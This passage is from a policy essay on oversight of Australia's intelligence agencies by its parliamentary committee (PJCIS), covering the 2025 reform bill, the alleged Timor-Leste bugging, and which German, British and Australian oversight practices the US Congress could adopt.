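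Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (PJCIS) reports on the agencies' spending long after the money is gone. On 3 December 2025 the committee announced in a *PJCIS Media Release* (2025) that it was satisfied with the six agencies' spending in 2023–24, a financial year that had ended 17 months earlier, and with their efforts to get value for money. The public can learn from this that the committee found no serious fault in the agencies' management, but very little about whether the agencies did anything they shouldn't have.

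The 2001 Act kept the committee from examining that question. The committee was "specifically precluded from reviewing operational matters", as the Senate Finance and Public Administration Legislation Committee put it when considering a 2018 bill from Senator Rex Patrick. The bill would have allowed such reviews, but it never became law.

An alleged operation in Timor-Leste shows what such a committee can miss. A former officer of Australia's foreign intelligence service and his lawyer alleged that the service bugged the Timorese government's offices in 2004, while the two countries were negotiating over oil and gas worth billions of dollars. The allegation became public in 2013. The Australian government has never confirmed it, but it prosecuted both men for disclosing secrets. If the allegation is true, a committee reading the service's accounts might have found only properly documented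 spending on travel and fairly priced equipment. Critics objected to spying on a poor neighbour for commercial advantage, which the committee couldn't have examined even if it had noticed the spending.

The Australian Parliament's *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Bill 2025* (2025) passed on 27 November 2025 and became law a week later. It extends the committee's remit to four more bodies, but covers only the intelligence work of three of them, including the federal police. The committee can also ask the Inspector-General to investigate whether an agency's operational activities were lawful and proper, and the Inspector-General must brief the committee every year.

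The committee still can't investigate an operation itself. The Australian Parliamentary Library noted in its digest of the bill that the Inspector-General can decline the committee's request to investigate. If an investigation goes ahead, the Inspector-General must take reasonable steps to give the committee a written response, unless that would harm security, defence or foreign relations. As introduced, the bill also barred the committee from publishing classified information without written permission from the head of the relevant agency. An agency head could therefore limit what the public learned from the committee about a failure at that agency.

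The committee's *Advisory report on the Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Bill* went further than the bill, recommending that the chair and deputy chair each be allowed one personal aide with a security clearance. It also recommended that ministers who object to publishing part of a report tell the committee, in confidence, which legal ground they rely on. Ministers could still object, but members would be able to dispute the objection.

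Workload may limit the committee as much as the law does. The Strategist's *Further reforms required for parliamentary oversight of intelligence agencies* complained that the main reforms had taken eight years and compared the committee's staffing pressures with those of the British ISC. The committee also has to review proposed security laws, often in a hurry. In August 2026 it reported on a bill that widened the government's power to veto universities' foreign partnerships. The committee had held one 90-minute public hearing, and the lower house passed the bill the day it received the report, according to Times Higher Education's *Enhanced research veto powers rushed through Australian parliament*. Only members of the governing Labor Party and the opposition coalition sit on the committee, so smaller parties had no part in its review.

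### What could work in the United States

Congress can refuse money without bringing down the President, so its members can use a veto over secret spending more freely than members of a German governing party can. The American intelligence committees already have something close to the German panel's power through the secret schedule of amounts. The German panel decides before the Bundestag votes on the budget, and the American committees must also decide before Congress votes, because *Chadha* rules out a committee veto afterwards.

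The rule that gave Germany's military counter-intelligence service its own budget chapter would be easy to copy. If the NSA pays for its AI benchmarking under a broader heading, the committees could require a separate line in the classified annex covering staff, computing and contractors. They could also partly adopt Germany's practice of publishing a total for each service. Germany has published the BND's budget for years, while the NSA's is still secret.

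Congress could also include auditors in its meetings on intelligence budgets. Germany's Federal Court of Audit speaks at every meeting where the German panel takes up the services' plans, so members don't depend entirely on the services to explain their figures. GAO could do the same for American intelligence spending if Congress replaced the directive that limits its access. Letting members of different committees attend each other's meetings would take only a change in Congress's own rules. The Senate already reserves seats on its Intelligence Committee for members of four other committees, including Appropriations. It could add the Commerce Committee, which oversees CAISI, so that at least one senator would see both the civilian and the classified testing.

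The Australian request to an inspector-general would transfer less well to the United States, because it depends on an official who can displease the government and stay in office, which American inspectors general can no longer count on. The British arrangement has a similar weakness, because the ISC relies on the Prime Minister to extend its remit and clear its reports. But a Prime Minister who treats the committee badly has to face its members, some from the governing party, in a Parliament that can remove the government. A President serves a fixed term and so risks much less by treating a committee badly.

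The right of a minority in Germany's parliament to demand an inquiry may be the most useful idea for Congress. A quarter of the Bundestag's members can force it to set up a committee of inquiry. When the opposition held only about a fifth of the seats in 2014, the Bundestag temporarily lowered the requirement to 120 members. A parliamentary system needs such a rule because the government's parties normally control every committee. Congress has the same problem whenever the President's party holds both chambers, as it did throughout 2026. Either chamber could change its rules to let a quarter of a committee's members demand a document. Democrats would have to adopt the rule after they take control in January, when it would mainly help Republicans.
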